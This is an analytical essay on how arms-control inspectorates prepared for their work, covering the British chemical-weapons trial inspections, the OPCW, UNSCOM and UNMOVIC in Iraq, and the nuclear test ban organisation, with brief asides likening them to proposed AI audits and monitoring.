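Routine visits to declared plants would miss a weapon hidden somewhere else. The United Kingdom's *Verification and Compliance* (1984) therefore argued that the treaty also needed challenge inspections. But a challenge inspection could take foreign inspectors into any military base, including one that stored nuclear weapons. Between 1988 and 1990, the British government rehearsed six challenge inspections at its own sites. In Hansard (1990), the record of the British parliament, the defence minister Archie Hamilton said the aim was to test whether Britain could demonstrate compliance while protecting its legitimate security interests. He also claimed that Britain was the first country to do practical work on the subject.

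The first two rehearsals took place at ordinary ammunition depots in October 1988 and March 1989. The first depot covered about 20 square kilometres and had more than 200 storage buildings, which four inspectors had two days to examine. The British report to the Conference on Disarmament warned that even five inspectors might be too few for a very large site. It recommended adding support staff to seal the gates and watch the traffic, because the hosts could move a lot of ammunition out in 48 hours. At the second depot, the inspectors refused a tour until they had sealed every gate.

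The inspectors also had no good way to prove that a shell was not a chemical weapon. Handbooks of markings were not proof and might be classified. An X-ray could show liquid inside a shell but might miss a powder, and it could reveal secret design details. The hosts could fire the shell if they had a suitable range, or cut it open with a small explosive charge, though that was dangerous. The trials exposed this gap more than eight years before the treaty took effect, which left time to develop better instruments.

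Neither depot held anything very secret, so for the second exercise the organisers declared some areas "sensitive" and restricted access to them. The later inspections went to places with real secrets, where the hosts' instinct to give away as little as possible caused trouble. Drawing on his work as technical adviser to the British delegation in Geneva, Cooper (1990) recalls in *Inspections on Request* that inspectors who had to argue for each bit of access grew frustrated, especially when they finally got into a building and found it empty. They became more suspicious and demanded to see more.

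The British team tried a different approach at a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons. Seeing the whole storage area would have shown the inspectors how many weapons Britain kept there, so the hosts invited them to choose any 20% of the bunkers. The inspectors then waited outside while the hosts covered sensitive features in the chosen bunkers. Anyone who went in or out had to pass a check, so that nobody could remove anything. When the inspectors entered, they found nuclear weapons in some of the bunkers.

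The inspectors chose which bunkers to inspect, so the two sides did not have to negotiate access to each one. The hosts did not know the choice in advance and so could not have prepared a few clean bunkers. The inspectors still could not work out how much the whole area contained. They also lacked portable equipment to confirm that the weapons they saw were not chemical, but Cooper reports that such equipment later became available.

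The British used the same method, called random selective access, at a site that designed and produced parts for nuclear weapons. They divided its most sensitive building into about forty zones and let the inspectors choose up to 20% of them. Even with a nuclear scientist on the team, the inspectors could not work out what the building was for.

Cooper argues that the free choice of zones practically ruled out hidden chemical weapons in any of them, but the odds of detection are lower than this suggests. If inspectors pick eight of forty zones at random, a government hiding material in a single zone has an 80% chance of escaping detection. If the material takes up five zones, the inspectors will reach at least one of them about 69% of the time. Few governments would want to run even a one-in-five risk of public exposure, and a large stockpile needs a lot of space. The method therefore probably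 deters large violations well, but small ones less so.

### What the trials changed in the treaty

Other governments followed Britain's example. The Federal Republic of Germany published its *Report on a trial challenge inspection* in March 1990, and France held its first practice challenge inspection at an army ammunition depot that June. The papers of the Conference on Disarmament also include trial reports from Egypt and a second one from France. Britain and Germany then carried out two joint practice challenge inspections. Britain reported on others at civil chemical plants in June 1991, according to CBW Events' online list of documents, *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations*.

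This work most clearly affected the treaty's rules on managed access. The British paper of 1989 already included the precautions with papers, computers and equipment that the treaty now allows, as well as the idea of sending a single inspector into some areas. The treaty also allows random selective access, which came out of the later rehearsals. It provides for monitoring the vehicles that leave a challenged site, which partly addresses the British worry about the first 48 hours, though inspectors may still have to wait 108 hours to get in.

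The trials also mattered to a bigger argument over whether a state could refuse a challenge inspection altogether. Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, described the question as unsettled ten months before the negotiators finished. Many non-aligned states were reluctant to accept compulsory inspections, and the American administration was leaning towards a limited right of refusal. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe had set a recent precedent by letting a state refuse a challenge inspection if it offered other assurances. Britain could answer the case for refusal by pointing out that it had let inspectors into a nuclear weapons store and kept its secrets.

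The final treaty contains no right of refusal. The trial inspections are very unlikely to have decided this on their own. Thränert and Tucker (2007), in *Freeing the World of Chemical Weapons*, attribute the treaty's completion mainly to the end of the Cold War and the threat of chemical attack in the 1991 Gulf War. But a government that wanted to agree still had to satisfy its own defence ministry, and the trials gave it evidence to present.

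Private companies could accept inspectors seeing a plant, but they worried that competitors would learn what the inspectors had seen. Greco reports that the main Western industry associations supported the treaty in principle, met the negotiators regularly and strongly favoured facility agreements, which set out in advance what inspectors may see at a particular plant. The agreements were expensive to negotiate, and Sweden proposed doing without them so that inspectors could visit more plants. The final treaty kept them for Schedule 2 plants, unless both sides agree that one isn't needed.

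In 1989 France proposed collecting the rules on secrecy in a separate annex. By 1991 the draft annex required every employee of the inspectorate to sign a secrecy agreement and provided for a commission to settle disputes over leaks. A companion draft sorted information into four classes, from facts anyone could read to documents that could never leave the plant. Greco thought the rules on leaks were too vague and pointed out that nobody had decided who would write the classification system. Much of that work passed to the Preparatory Commission.

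### Four years of preparation in The Hague

The Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992) included a text that set up a preparatory commission, so preparation could begin as soon as states signed. The negotiators of the nuclear test ban did the same a few years later. The chemical weapons commission first met in The Hague in February 1993. All signatory states could take part, and a provisional secretariat under Ian Kenyon, a British diplomat, did the daily work. Working Group A dealt with money, staff and organisation, and Working Group B dealt with verification. Groups of experts from the member states prepared the details for both.

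Governments had to agree on almost everything, which took time. The OPCW's *Index of Official Documents of the Preparatory Commission* shows that in September 1994, 20 months after the signing, the experts on personnel were still sending delegations a questionnaire about the staff policy they wanted. Anything the expert groups agreed on was provisional until the member states approved it, which they could do only once the treaty was in force.

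In March 1996 the OPCW Preparatory Commission (1996) adopted health and safety regulations for the future organisation and immediately applied them to itself, so the first inspectors could train under much the same safety rules they would later work under.

The work on equipment and laboratories continued what the trials had begun. Inspectors needed to identify chemicals in a sample with a gas chromatograph and mass spectrometer, which separates a mixture and identifies its components. This can easily reveal a company's whole recipe. IDSA's *Preparing For The 4th Review Conference Of The Chemical Weapons Convention*, an article from an Indian research institute, describes how delegations worked on "blinding" software, which reports only yes or no. Israel took an active part in this work but has never ratified the treaty.

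An accused state also has to be able to trust the laboratory that analyses its samples. Finland had been publishing research on sampling and analysis for years when it presented the thirteenth report in its series to the Conference on Disarmament (1988). While the preparatory commission was working, laboratories in many countries tested themselves on samples whose contents they did not know. They could do this easily before the treaty took effect, because practising on prepared samples does not require permission to enter a factory.

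The commission's greatest difficulty was that the treaty took effect more than two years later than the planners had hoped. It could enter into force in January 1995 at the earliest, two years after the signing, and many people expected states to meet that date. Although states signed quickly, they were slow to ratify. The OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Report of the Commission* (1995) counted 160 signatures by December 1995, when the treaty was still well short of the 65 ratifications it needed. The 65th came in October 1996, so the treaty entered into force on 29 April 1997.

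The extra time was of some use because the expert groups were far from finished in January 1995. But the signatories had to keep paying for a secretariat that could not inspect anything. This helps explain why they tied the second wave of hiring to the 65th ratification and left so little time for training.

The commission also did not know how much work there would be. *Chemical Weapons Challenges Ahead* (van Ham, van der Meer and Ellahi, 2017) puts the Russian stockpile at 40,000 tonnes and the American one at 28,000, and neither country was among the first 65 to ratify. If both stayed out, the inspectors would mainly visit chemical plants, but if both joined, they would have to spend years watching the destruction of the world's two largest chemical arsenals. The US Senate approved the treaty only days before it took effect, and Russia did not ratify until November 1997, so planners in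 The Hague could not be very confident about how many munitions experts they would need.

### The first inspectors

The OPCW Preparatory Commission had no training centre, so it relied on facilities lent by member states. In March 1996 it authorised Kenyon to make a separate arrangement with each state that offered a facility. The commission closed its sixteenth and last session on 15 April 1997, two weeks before the treaty took effect. Its trainees still could not become inspectors, because the OPCW, which would employ them, did not yet exist.

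The organisation still had no head on 29 April. Its member states met for the first time on 6 May and appointed José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, as director-general a week later. According to an OPCW document from that conference, he then appointed 110 inspectors and four assistants from 45 countries. Another seven trainees were still in the third module and remained on probation. All 121 were citizens of states that had joined the treaty. Since 148 trainees had started in January, the other 27 had either dropped out or come from countries that had not yet ratified. The secretariat could not employ the second group until their countries ratified.

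The first inspectors took up their posts in time. States had 30 days after entry into force to submit their first declarations, so the inspectors had little to inspect before the end of May, and inspections began in June. This gap let the OPCW appoint a director-general and hire its staff without missing an inspection, and a similar gap would help any new inspectorate.

But the organisation was already short of people. The same document called for a second group of at least 90 trainees as soon as possible, including 40 specialists in chemical weapons and munitions and 39 in the chemical industry. The commission had begun selecting candidates in 1996, but according to the OPCW (1998), the second course did not open until January 1998. By then the first course had produced 122 inspectors and four assistants. Starting the second group in early 1997 would have prevented much of the shortage,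 but governments would have had to pay for it before they knew whether the United States and Russia would join. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, cited reports that the organisation would need about $50 million for 1997.

### Late declarations and unfinished business

The inspectorate had to check states' declarations, but many states sent theirs late or incomplete. Before it can make a declaration, a government has to know which companies handle the listed chemicals, and it usually needs a law that requires companies to report. According to the IDSA article, progress on such laws was uneven in the early years. Nearly all the declarations arrived on paper, which made them slow to analyse.

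The most serious gap was in the American declaration. Congress did not pass a law to carry out the treaty until October 1998, and the government did not declare its chemical industry until 2000, eleven years after a successful trial inspection at an American chemical plant. In the meantime, inspectors visited chemical plants in other countries but not in the United States. The Akzo trial had shown that an American company could host inspectors, but only Congress could require the rest of the industry to do so.

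Better preparation could have reduced the delays elsewhere. Many smaller governments had few officials who understood the chemical industry, and some had never written a law of this kind. The OPCW later published a kit to help governments draft their laws, and in 2003 it adopted a plan to help them meet their obligations. Neither required the treaty to be in force, so the commission could have done more of this work between 1993 and 1997, when it had no inspections to carry out.

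The commission also left some questions for the member states to settle. Kelle, in *Setting Up the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, reports that the first conference had under three weeks to approve the commission's provisional decisions, resolve the issues it had left open and set up the organisation's structure. Of the 117 signatory states that attended, only 80 had ratified in time to take part in the decisions. The conference approved the commission's confidentiality policy, but other issues took longer to settle, including how dilute a mixture of a listed chemical had to be before a plant no longer needed to declare it. Chemists could easily measure the concentration, but states disagreed over how many companies would have to report, and for some chemicals the disagreement lasted more than ten years.

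The trials revealed problems that the final rules did not fully solve. In 1989, the German inspectors pointed out that a company could make a listed chemical in a unit outside the inspection. Eighteen years later, Thränert and Tucker were still calling for more inspections of flexible plants that do not make listed chemicals but could easily switch to them. They also wanted inspectors to use sampling more at industrial sites. Sampling had caused no difficulty in the German and American trials of 1989, but member states may decide not to use a method even after trials show that it works.

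### The seven-year limit on staff

The OPCW limits most of its staff to about seven years of service. The IDSA article presents the limit as a way to ensure turnover and notes that the organisation was still moving to the new system in 2003.

Turnover brings in people who know current industrial methods and gives more countries a chance to place their nationals. It also helps keep the inspectorate independent, because inspectors who cannot stay have less reason to please their superiors to win promotion, and no group of officials can run it for decades. But an inspector who will need a new job in a few years may look to a government ministry or a chemical company at home, and may not want to upset either.

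The loss of experience is easier to estimate. With 126 inspectors and assistants, a strict seven-year limit means replacing about 18 a year, each of whom needs months of training. A new organisation also hires most of its inspectors at once, so their terms would end together. If the OPCW had started everyone's seven years in 1997, its whole first group would have left in 2004. A new organisation can avoid this by spreading out the departures, but some inspectors then have to leave early or stay beyond the limit.

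The loss matters most for challenge inspections. Inspectors who visit chemical plants or watch weapons being destroyed learn from colleagues and from hundreds of real inspections. But no state requested a challenge inspection, so several generations of inspectors served without taking part in one. The people who had worked out managed access in British bunkers had long since moved on, and their successors could learn it only from manuals and exercises.

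## Iraq, 1991–2003: an unprepared inspectorate and its trained successor

Iraq had to accept inspectors because it had lost a war, whereas states that joined the Chemical Weapons Convention had chosen to accept them. In April 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its missiles with ranges above 150 kilometres. The IAEA took charge of the nuclear inspections, and the Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to handle the rest. UNSCOM had a team in Iraq within two months.

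In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Iraq kept the new inspectors out until November 2002, which gave them almost three years to prepare. The two inspectorates are unusually easy to compare because they worked in the same country, at many of the same sites and with similar powers. The comparison is imperfect, however, because UNMOVIC could use everything its predecessor had learned and began inspections while American troops were gathering in the Gulf. Much of the evidence comes from one source, UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, which the inspectors wrote in 2007. They were frank about mistakes in both bodies, but they were judging their own work.

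### Learning on the job

Many people expected UNSCOM to finish within about a year, so nobody designed it to last. Governments lent it almost all its staff and went on paying them, and the On-Site Inspection Agency supplied some of the Americans. Chief inspectors had three days of training in Bahrain before a mission, and everyone else learned in Iraq. UNSCOM had no standard procedures, so chief inspectors took samples and protected their communications in whatever way they already knew. A single officer, also on loan, coordinated the missions.

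In October 1991 UNSCOM's executive chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, told the Security Council that he still had no approved budget. He had to spend much of his time asking governments for money, aircraft and equipment.

Borrowing inspectors from governments let UNSCOM start quickly. This was a great advantage because in the summer of 1991 Iraq was secretly destroying weapons and many of the documents that described them. In the early years many countries offered their best experts, and the most able of them came back repeatedly. But governments later sent less experienced people, and UNSCOM often could not get the same inspectors for a return visit, so their replacements spent much of their time getting to know the site and its staff.

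Iraq's first declarations omitted its nuclear and biological programmes. A former inspector, writing in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, describes the fourth nuclear inspection team's attempt to enter a military site. Armed guards blocked the unarmed inspectors, who could see Iraqis loading equipment onto trucks and driving it out of the back gate. When the inspectors gave chase, the Iraqis shot at them. Aircraft and satellites tracked the convoy, but Iraq would not let the team see the equipment, and the Security Council had to send UNSCOM's chairman. Britain's rehearsals at ammunition depots had already exposed part of this problem. Training could have led the team to post someone at the back gate, but it would not have prevented the shooting.

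The Council had given inspectors the right to go anywhere at any time, but it had also told them to respect Iraq's sovereignty. Iraq cited its sovereignty to contest visits to presidential palaces, security offices and stores of conventional weapons.

By the mid-1990s Iraq had admitted concealing parts of all its programmes. Unlike the missile inspectors of 1988, UNSCOM's teams could not simply check declarations, so they became investigators. They exposed Iraq's work on the nerve agent VX by combining several kinds of evidence. Purchase records and foreign suppliers showed that Iraq had bought large quantities of the ingredients, defectors described attempts to put VX into weapons, and chemists found its breakdown products on factory equipment.

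The chemists did not find those traces until 1997. Inspectors also checked fragments of special missile warheads in 1992 but did not sample them thoroughly until 1998. UNMOVIC's staff concluded that sampling should have been routine from the beginning. UNSCOM was even slower on biological weapons. It put fewer people on biology because Iraq had declared no biological weapons, while chemical weapons and missiles offered quick, visible results. Inspectors eventually learned that about 30 facilities had contributed to the biological programme.

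Poor coordination among UNSCOM's teams caused some embarrassment. Teams from different disciplines turned up at the same site at the same time, and one team might arrive at a site that it thought was new but that another team inspected regularly. UNSCOM also had no reliable central registry, so staff mislaid some documents and others were stolen.

### A baseline for long-term monitoring

UNSCOM also had to keep Iraq from rebuilding what it had lost. Many Iraqi factories made legal products with equipment that could also make weapons. Before inspectors could monitor such a factory, they needed a baseline inspection to record what each building was for and what it contained. They could then tag important equipment and install cameras.

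Iraq began sending regular declarations for these sites in 1994, three years after the first inspections. Monitoring teams lived in Iraq for about three months at a time. From 1996 UNSCOM also checked imports of equipment with possible weapons uses, at the border or a customs depot and again after a factory had installed it. The cameras were less dependable because sunlight blinded some, dust covered others, and Iraqi staff often avoided using a machine if a camera was pointing at it.

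Monitoring seems to have worked. Iraq tried to hide some banned missile projects in 1992 and 1993 but stopped them once the monitoring system was fully running. UNMOVIC's staff believed Iraq resumed such work only while inspectors were away between 1999 and 2002. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's arms industry, said after defecting in 1995 that inspections had deterred Iraq from restarting its programmes.

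In 1999, after UNSCOM had left Iraq, a UN panel concluded that the inspectors had eliminated "the bulk" of the banned programmes, though important questions remained, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group. But by then the improvised inspectorate had lost the trust it needed to continue.

### The charge of spying

UNSCOM relied on intelligence services to find what Iraq was hiding. The United States lent it a U-2 spy plane. Governments supplied and interpreted nearly all its satellite images, and one government provided the encryption for its messages. Governments also employed the inspectors who saw inside Iraqi military sites, and UNSCOM could hardly know what those inspectors told their employers.

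Iraq complained that UNSCOM was gathering intelligence that others might use to attack it, and for a time banned American inspectors. In January 1999, allegations emerged that American intelligence officials and UNSCOM had cooperated improperly, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan*. The Acronym Institute describes accusations of American domination and even espionage.

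It is well established that UNSCOM depended on a few governments. The UN's own account is less clear on whether an intelligence service used inspections for its own purposes. Inspectors looking back in 2007 described a strong perception that UNSCOM was under American influence and "compromised", which does not confirm the charge. The suspicion alone did damage because UNSCOM could not easily disprove it, and Iraq could now present any refusal of access as self-defence.

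The effect on UNSCOM's standing showed when the UN sought a leader for its successor. According to UNMOVIC's chronology, Secretary-General Kofi Annan nominated Ekeus on 17 January 2000. Russia rejected him the same day, and France and China asked for more consultations, even though he had left UNSCOM in 1997, well before the spying allegations. All three governments had abstained on the resolution creating UNMOVIC, so their objections were probably about more than spying. The Council settled on Hans Blix, a Swedish lawyer and former head of the IAEA.

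### Three years of preparation

Blix started work on 1 March 2000 and had 45 days to propose how UNMOVIC would operate. The Council approved his plan on 13 April. The UN would employ and pay the staff, who could not take instructions from any government. Governments could give UNMOVIC intelligence but would receive none in return, and all of it would go through a single office. This made UNMOVIC easier to defend but probably reduced the intelligence it received, because intelligence services like to hear whether their tips were useful.

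UNMOVIC was funded by the same 0.8% share of Iraq's UN-supervised oil sales that had supported UNSCOM since 1996. Iraq was in effect paying for its own inspection, but unlike an AI company that hires its own auditor, it could not withhold the money or choose the inspectors. The steady income let UNMOVIC buy most of its equipment and train people to use it before they left for Iraq. UNMOVIC also bought commercial satellite images, which by 2003 could show details 60 centimetres across. The commercial images available to UNSCOM in 1991 were much poorer.

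UNMOVIC (2000) reported to the Council that Blix had 42 professional staff of 20 nationalities by the end of August 2000. Headquarters could not provide enough inspectors, so he built a roster of people who would receive short UN contracts for each period in Iraq. Everyone on the roster had to take a training course.

UNMOVIC ran six basic courses, each a month long, before inspections began. The first was in the summer of 2000, and the others were near Paris, then in Vienna, Ottawa, Geneva and Vienna again. A typical course had between 54 and 59 participants. The second had participants of 23 nationalities, according to UNMOVIC's *Third quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2000). They studied Iraq's weapons programmes, the inspectors' legal rights and their own technical fields, as well as the country's history, religion and culture. France provided health and safety training and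 visits to relevant sites. In his introductory lecture in Geneva, *Fifth General Training Course for future UNMOVIC Inspectors*, Blix (2002) also listed the results of past inspections as a subject.

Basic courses gave people from very different backgrounds the same minimum training. From April 2001 UNMOVIC added practical courses in specific inspection skills, and more than 80 people from the roster had attended one by May 2002, according to UNMOVIC (2002). Headquarters staff trained separately to be chief inspectors. In September 2002 China hosted an advanced course for 15 chemical experts. The roster grew from 23 people in late 2000 to 267 in November 2002. None of them could practise at an Iraqi site, but they got to know some of the people they would work with.

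Staff also wrote a handbook covering the conduct of inspections, Iraq's obligations, media relations and technical tasks such as tagging missiles. Its sampling rules addressed problems UNSCOM had encountered. Inspectors would split a sample, if possible into four parts, sending two to separate outside laboratories, giving one to Iraq and keeping one for reference. This would make it harder for Iraq to dismiss a result as one laboratory's mistake.

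UNMOVIC declared itself ready in May 2001, fifteen months after Blix started, according to the UN library's summary of UNMOVIC's *Note by the Secretary-General* (2001). It then had to stay ready for eighteen months without knowing whether Iraq would let it in. A roster suited this uncertainty because most inspectors cost little until Blix called them up.

### Working through UNSCOM's archive

The new staff inherited more than seven years of UNSCOM's inspection reports, photographs, samples and Iraqi documents. They began with the conclusions UNSCOM had reported to the Council, including those in its long final report (UNSCOM, 1999), and checked them against the original material. They listed what remained unresolved, such as chemicals that Iraq had imported but could not account for, and grouped these items into "clusters". For each cluster, they described what Iraq could do to resolve it.

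Inspectors would use the list to decide where to look, and Iraq would use it to see what it still had to prove. Compiling it was the one large task that did not require entry to Iraq, yet the staff finished it very late. In November 2000 Blix hoped to show his advisory board a draft or a progress report by its next meeting, in February. The staff were still compiling the clusters of issues when inspections began in November 2002. They completed UNMOVIC's 173-page *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) on 6 March 2003, twelve days before they left Iraq.

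They had some excuse. Iraq handed over almost four years of overdue declarations only in October 2002, and in December it added another of more than 12,000 pages. UNSCOM's poor filing probably made the work harder too. But the inspectors' knowledge of the years up to 1998 had not changed, and an earlier edition covering those years would have been useful in January, when Iraq began to offer explanations.

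Inspectors who inherit an archive also inherit the assumptions of the people who made it. After years of being lied to, UNSCOM's later inspectors increasingly expected Iraq to prove that it had nothing left. Iraq had destroyed many weapons and records without witnesses, so it could not prove this for some items. The new staff could check UNSCOM's arithmetic but could not supply evidence that no longer existed, so the missing items stayed on the list.

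### Whether to hire the veterans

Blix had to decide how many of UNSCOM's people to bring into UNMOVIC. Experienced inspectors knew the sites, the Iraqi officials and how Iraq had hidden things. Very few people had ever produced germ weapons in bulk or loaded them into munitions, and those who had came from a handful of countries. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, argued that UNSCOM had uncovered much of Iraq's programmes and that its real weakness was shaky political support. It also said that some Council members wanted to keep experienced arms control professionals out of UNMOVIC to placate Iraq, and that Blix was resisting them.

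Opponents of hiring UNSCOM veterans could point out that the veterans brought UNSCOM's reputation as well as their expertise. If Iraq had already accused an inspector of spying, it could use the accusation as an excuse to deny access to a site, even if the inspector was honest. The Acronym Institute reported that doubts about UNMOVIC's independence persisted even after the Security Council had unanimously approved Blix's plan. Long experience of Iraqi deception might also have made veterans slow to believe a true answer.

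Blix let UNSCOM staff apply for jobs at UNMOVIC in competition with everyone else. About two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had already left by April 2000, according to USINFO (2000), a US government information service. UNMOVIC eventually kept roughly a third of the experienced staff, which is close to the share that had not yet left. This suggests that more veterans may have been lost because they left during the sixteen months between the last UNSCOM inspections and the approval of Blix's plan than because of any policy of excluding them.

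In 2003 the inspectorate had too few experienced staff, and training had not made up for the shortage. Blix had separated the people who planned and carried out inspections from those who analysed the results, so that busy inspectors would no longer have to do both jobs. He intended staff to rotate between the two divisions. But once inspections began, both divisions needed the same few experienced people, who could not lead teams in Iraq and write reports for the Council in New York at the same time.

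The effect of the new staff's independence is harder to judge. Because the inspectors came from many countries, Iraq could not easily accuse every team of serving a hidden agenda, and it let them in promptly. But Iraq was also facing an invasion, and might have let UNSCOM in just as promptly. A new inspectorate could reduce the conflict between experience and independence by keeping veterans at headquarters, where they could train newcomers and question the analysis without meeting the officials who distrusted them. UNMOVIC did some of this, but it had too few veterans and in the end needed them in Iraq.

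### Inspections from November 2002 to March 2003

Iraq agreed on 16 September 2002 to let inspectors return. Two weeks later, Blix and the head of the IAEA met Iraqi officials in Vienna to discuss the practical arrangements, using UNMOVIC's handbook as a reference. Blix and the IAEA head set out their understanding of the results in a letter, and Iraq confirmed most of the points. The Security Council then made the letter binding on Iraq in resolution 1441 of 8 November, whereas the American and Soviet delegations of 1988 had to negotiate until both sides agreed.

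The resolution required inspections to begin within 45 days, and UNMOVIC began them after 19. An advance party reached Baghdad on 18 November and started repairing UNSCOM's old offices. The first 11 inspectors, all from headquarters, arrived a week later and began inspections on 27 November, according to UNMOVIC's *Eleventh quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2002). Cortright, Millar and colleagues (2003), in *UN Weapons Inspections in Iraq*, counted more than 350 inspections by UNMOVIC and the IAEA together in the first two months, by which time UNMOVIC had over 100 inspectors and eight helicopters in the country.

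At the end of February, UNMOVIC had 202 staff from 60 countries in Iraq, according to its *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003). Only 84 were inspectors, partly because one group was replacing another. A second office in Mosul, open since early January, saved long journeys to sites in the north. By the time UNMOVIC withdrew on 18 March, it had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, including 88 that no inspector had visited before.

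The inspectors gave no notice of any inspection and saw no convincing evidence that Iraq had known where they were going. At sites that UNSCOM had inspected, they rebuilt the baseline, checking old tags and adding new ones. They collected more than 300 chemical and biological samples by the end of February and screened three-quarters of them at their own laboratory in Baghdad.

Other parts of the system took longer. The first surveillance flight did not take place until 17 February, after Iraq raised objections. The monitoring cameras were still in Cyprus at the end of that month. UNMOVIC asked 28 Iraqis for private interviews, and all of them refused at first. UNMOVIC could visit sites at close to full strength after about two months, but it needed roughly three to bring in most of its other tools, and it never obtained interviews it could fully trust.

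Some of UNMOVIC's difficulties were of its own making. Inspectors took photographs so badly focused or labelled that analysts could not use them, although UNSCOM had started well in 1991 by sending a professional photographer. Many interviewers from both inspectorates asked vague questions and hoped for a revealing answer. Better rehearsals would probably have exposed these faults, since preparing even one practice report would show inspectors that their photographs were unusable.

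### What the inspectors found

UNMOVIC's most important discovery was that all versions of the Al Samoud 2, a missile Iraq had declared, could fly further than 150 kilometres. Iraq's own test data showed flights beyond that range, and a panel of experts from six countries helped UNMOVIC confirm the finding. On 21 February UNMOVIC ordered Iraq to destroy the missiles, and Iraq agreed. Inspectors also found a small number of empty chemical munitions and began destroying about 50 litres of mustard agent that UNSCOM had sealed in 1998. The sample results available in February matched Iraq's declarations.

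In June 2003 Blix told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its weapons of mass destruction programmes, and no significant quantities of banned items. He added that weapons might still exist, but that nobody should assume they did just because Iraq could not account for them (UN News, *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq's weapons, Blix tells Security Council*, 2003). His inspectors had not managed to shorten the list of items unaccounted for.

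Later findings supported his caution. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, found no stockpiles. By mid-2007 UNMOVIC's staff thought much of what Iraq had declared after 1995 was accurate. There were exceptions. In 2004 Iraqi scientists told the Survey Group that they had destroyed biological agent at a site Iraq had never declared. UNMOVIC had inspected 411 sites without learning this, which suggests that preparation had equipped its inspectors well to check sites but less well to reconstruct events from twelve years earlier.

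### Findings without a decision

Governments that already disagreed about Iraq could all find support for their positions in UNMOVIC's reports. Blix distinguished between cooperation on "process", such as opening gates, where Iraq had generally been helpful, and cooperation on "substance", where he thought it should have done much more. Supporters of an invasion could cite the missing evidence, and opponents the access to sites and the clean samples.

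On 7 March Blix said he would rather have twice as much good information about sites than twice as many inspectors, according to the text published by Al-Bab, a website about the Arab world. About a dozen countries had given him leads, and his teams had followed up many of them. More staff or training would not have produced better leads.

Hans Blix's February report had warned that verified disarmament would take time even if Iraq cooperated fully. On 17 March he sent the Council his proposed programme of further work, and the inspectors left the next day. He briefed the Council on the programme on 19 March, the day the American and British attack began. Most Council members had not accepted that force was necessary, but UNMOVIC had no power to stop an attack, and its findings did not oblige any government to wait.

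Blix told the Council in April that UNMOVIC's inspectors were ready to return. In May the Council left open whether they would, as UN News' *Iraq* reported, and they never went back. UNMOVIC still had 350 experts from more than 50 countries on its roster when it submitted its final report, according to UN News, and it urged governments to find a way to preserve what it had built.

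## The nuclear test ban, 1996–2026: rehearsing inspections without a treaty in force

The body that would investigate suspected nuclear tests has been preparing inspections since 1997, far longer than the almost three years UNMOVIC waited for Iraq to let its inspectors in. It still cannot carry one out because the test ban treaty is not in force. Its staff have held three large field exercises, in Kazakhstan, Jordan and Namibia, and a series of smaller ones. Almost everything known about how these inspections would go comes from such rehearsals.

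The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions, however small. It requires the verification system to be ready when the treaty enters into force, so inspectors have to start training before then. A preparatory commission in Vienna, which has a permanent staff, is building the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, and people generally call both the CTBTO. A committee of the signatory states oversees the work on verification. It is called Working Group B, the same name as its counterpart in The Hague.

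The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states with nuclear technology have ratified it. In April 2026 the news agency AP counted nine that had not done so. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither. Russia ratified but revoked its ratification in 2023. In late 2025 the American and Russian governments threatened to resume testing. Robert Floyd, who heads the commission, wants China, Russia and the United States to ratify together, but six other states would still have to ratify.

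Unlike the planners in The Hague, who had a date in mind that proved too early, the planners in Vienna have no date for their treaty to take effect, so they can't time their training to finish just before the first inspection.

### The monitoring network

The commission is building a worldwide monitoring network as well as an inspectorate, and the network already works. Seismic stations record shocks in the ground, hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans, infrasound stations detect very low-frequency sound in the air, and radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive material from an explosion. The commission had certified 307 of the network's 337 planned facilities by November 2025, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* (2025).

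The network has detected real nuclear tests. In 2006, when it was far from complete, many stations picked up North Korea's first test, which had the force of about 600 tonnes of TNT, compared with about 15,000 for the Hiroshima bomb. Floyd told Chernenko in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, an interview for the Russian newspaper Kommersant, that the network can now detect an explosion of 500 tonnes anywhere in the world. Its designers had aimed for 1,000 tonnes.

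A government can host a station on its own territory without giving foreign inspectors a right to search the country, so the monitoring network could be built before the treaty took effect. Governments also benefit immediately, because the data help with earthquake monitoring, tsunami warnings and research on subjects such as whale migration. These benefits have helped the network survive political quarrels. Russia completed the last of its 32 facilities in December 2023, shortly after revoking its ratification, and still sends their data to Vienna. The people who run a monitoring network, which some have also proposed for AI, therefore get years of practice on real signals before the rules are binding.

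Inspectors get no such practice, because no state has to admit them before the treaty is in force. Yet the network can't replace inspectors. It may miss an explosion below 500 tonnes, and Floyd accepts that it will never be sensitive enough to rule out very small ones. Even when the stations record a clear shock, inspectors may have to visit the site to show that a nuclear explosion caused it, rather than an earthquake or a mining blast.

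### How an inspection would run

A member state that suspected a test would request an inspection, using data from the network, its own intelligence or both. The organisation's 51-member Executive Council would have 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 members would have to vote in favour. According to CTBTO's *Integrated Field Exercise 2014 (IFE14)*, staff in Vienna would open an operations centre while the council was still deciding, since the inspectors would have only six days to reach the country. Once there, they would check their equipment with the hosts and negotiate transport and supplies. They would have to start inspecting within 72 hours of landing.

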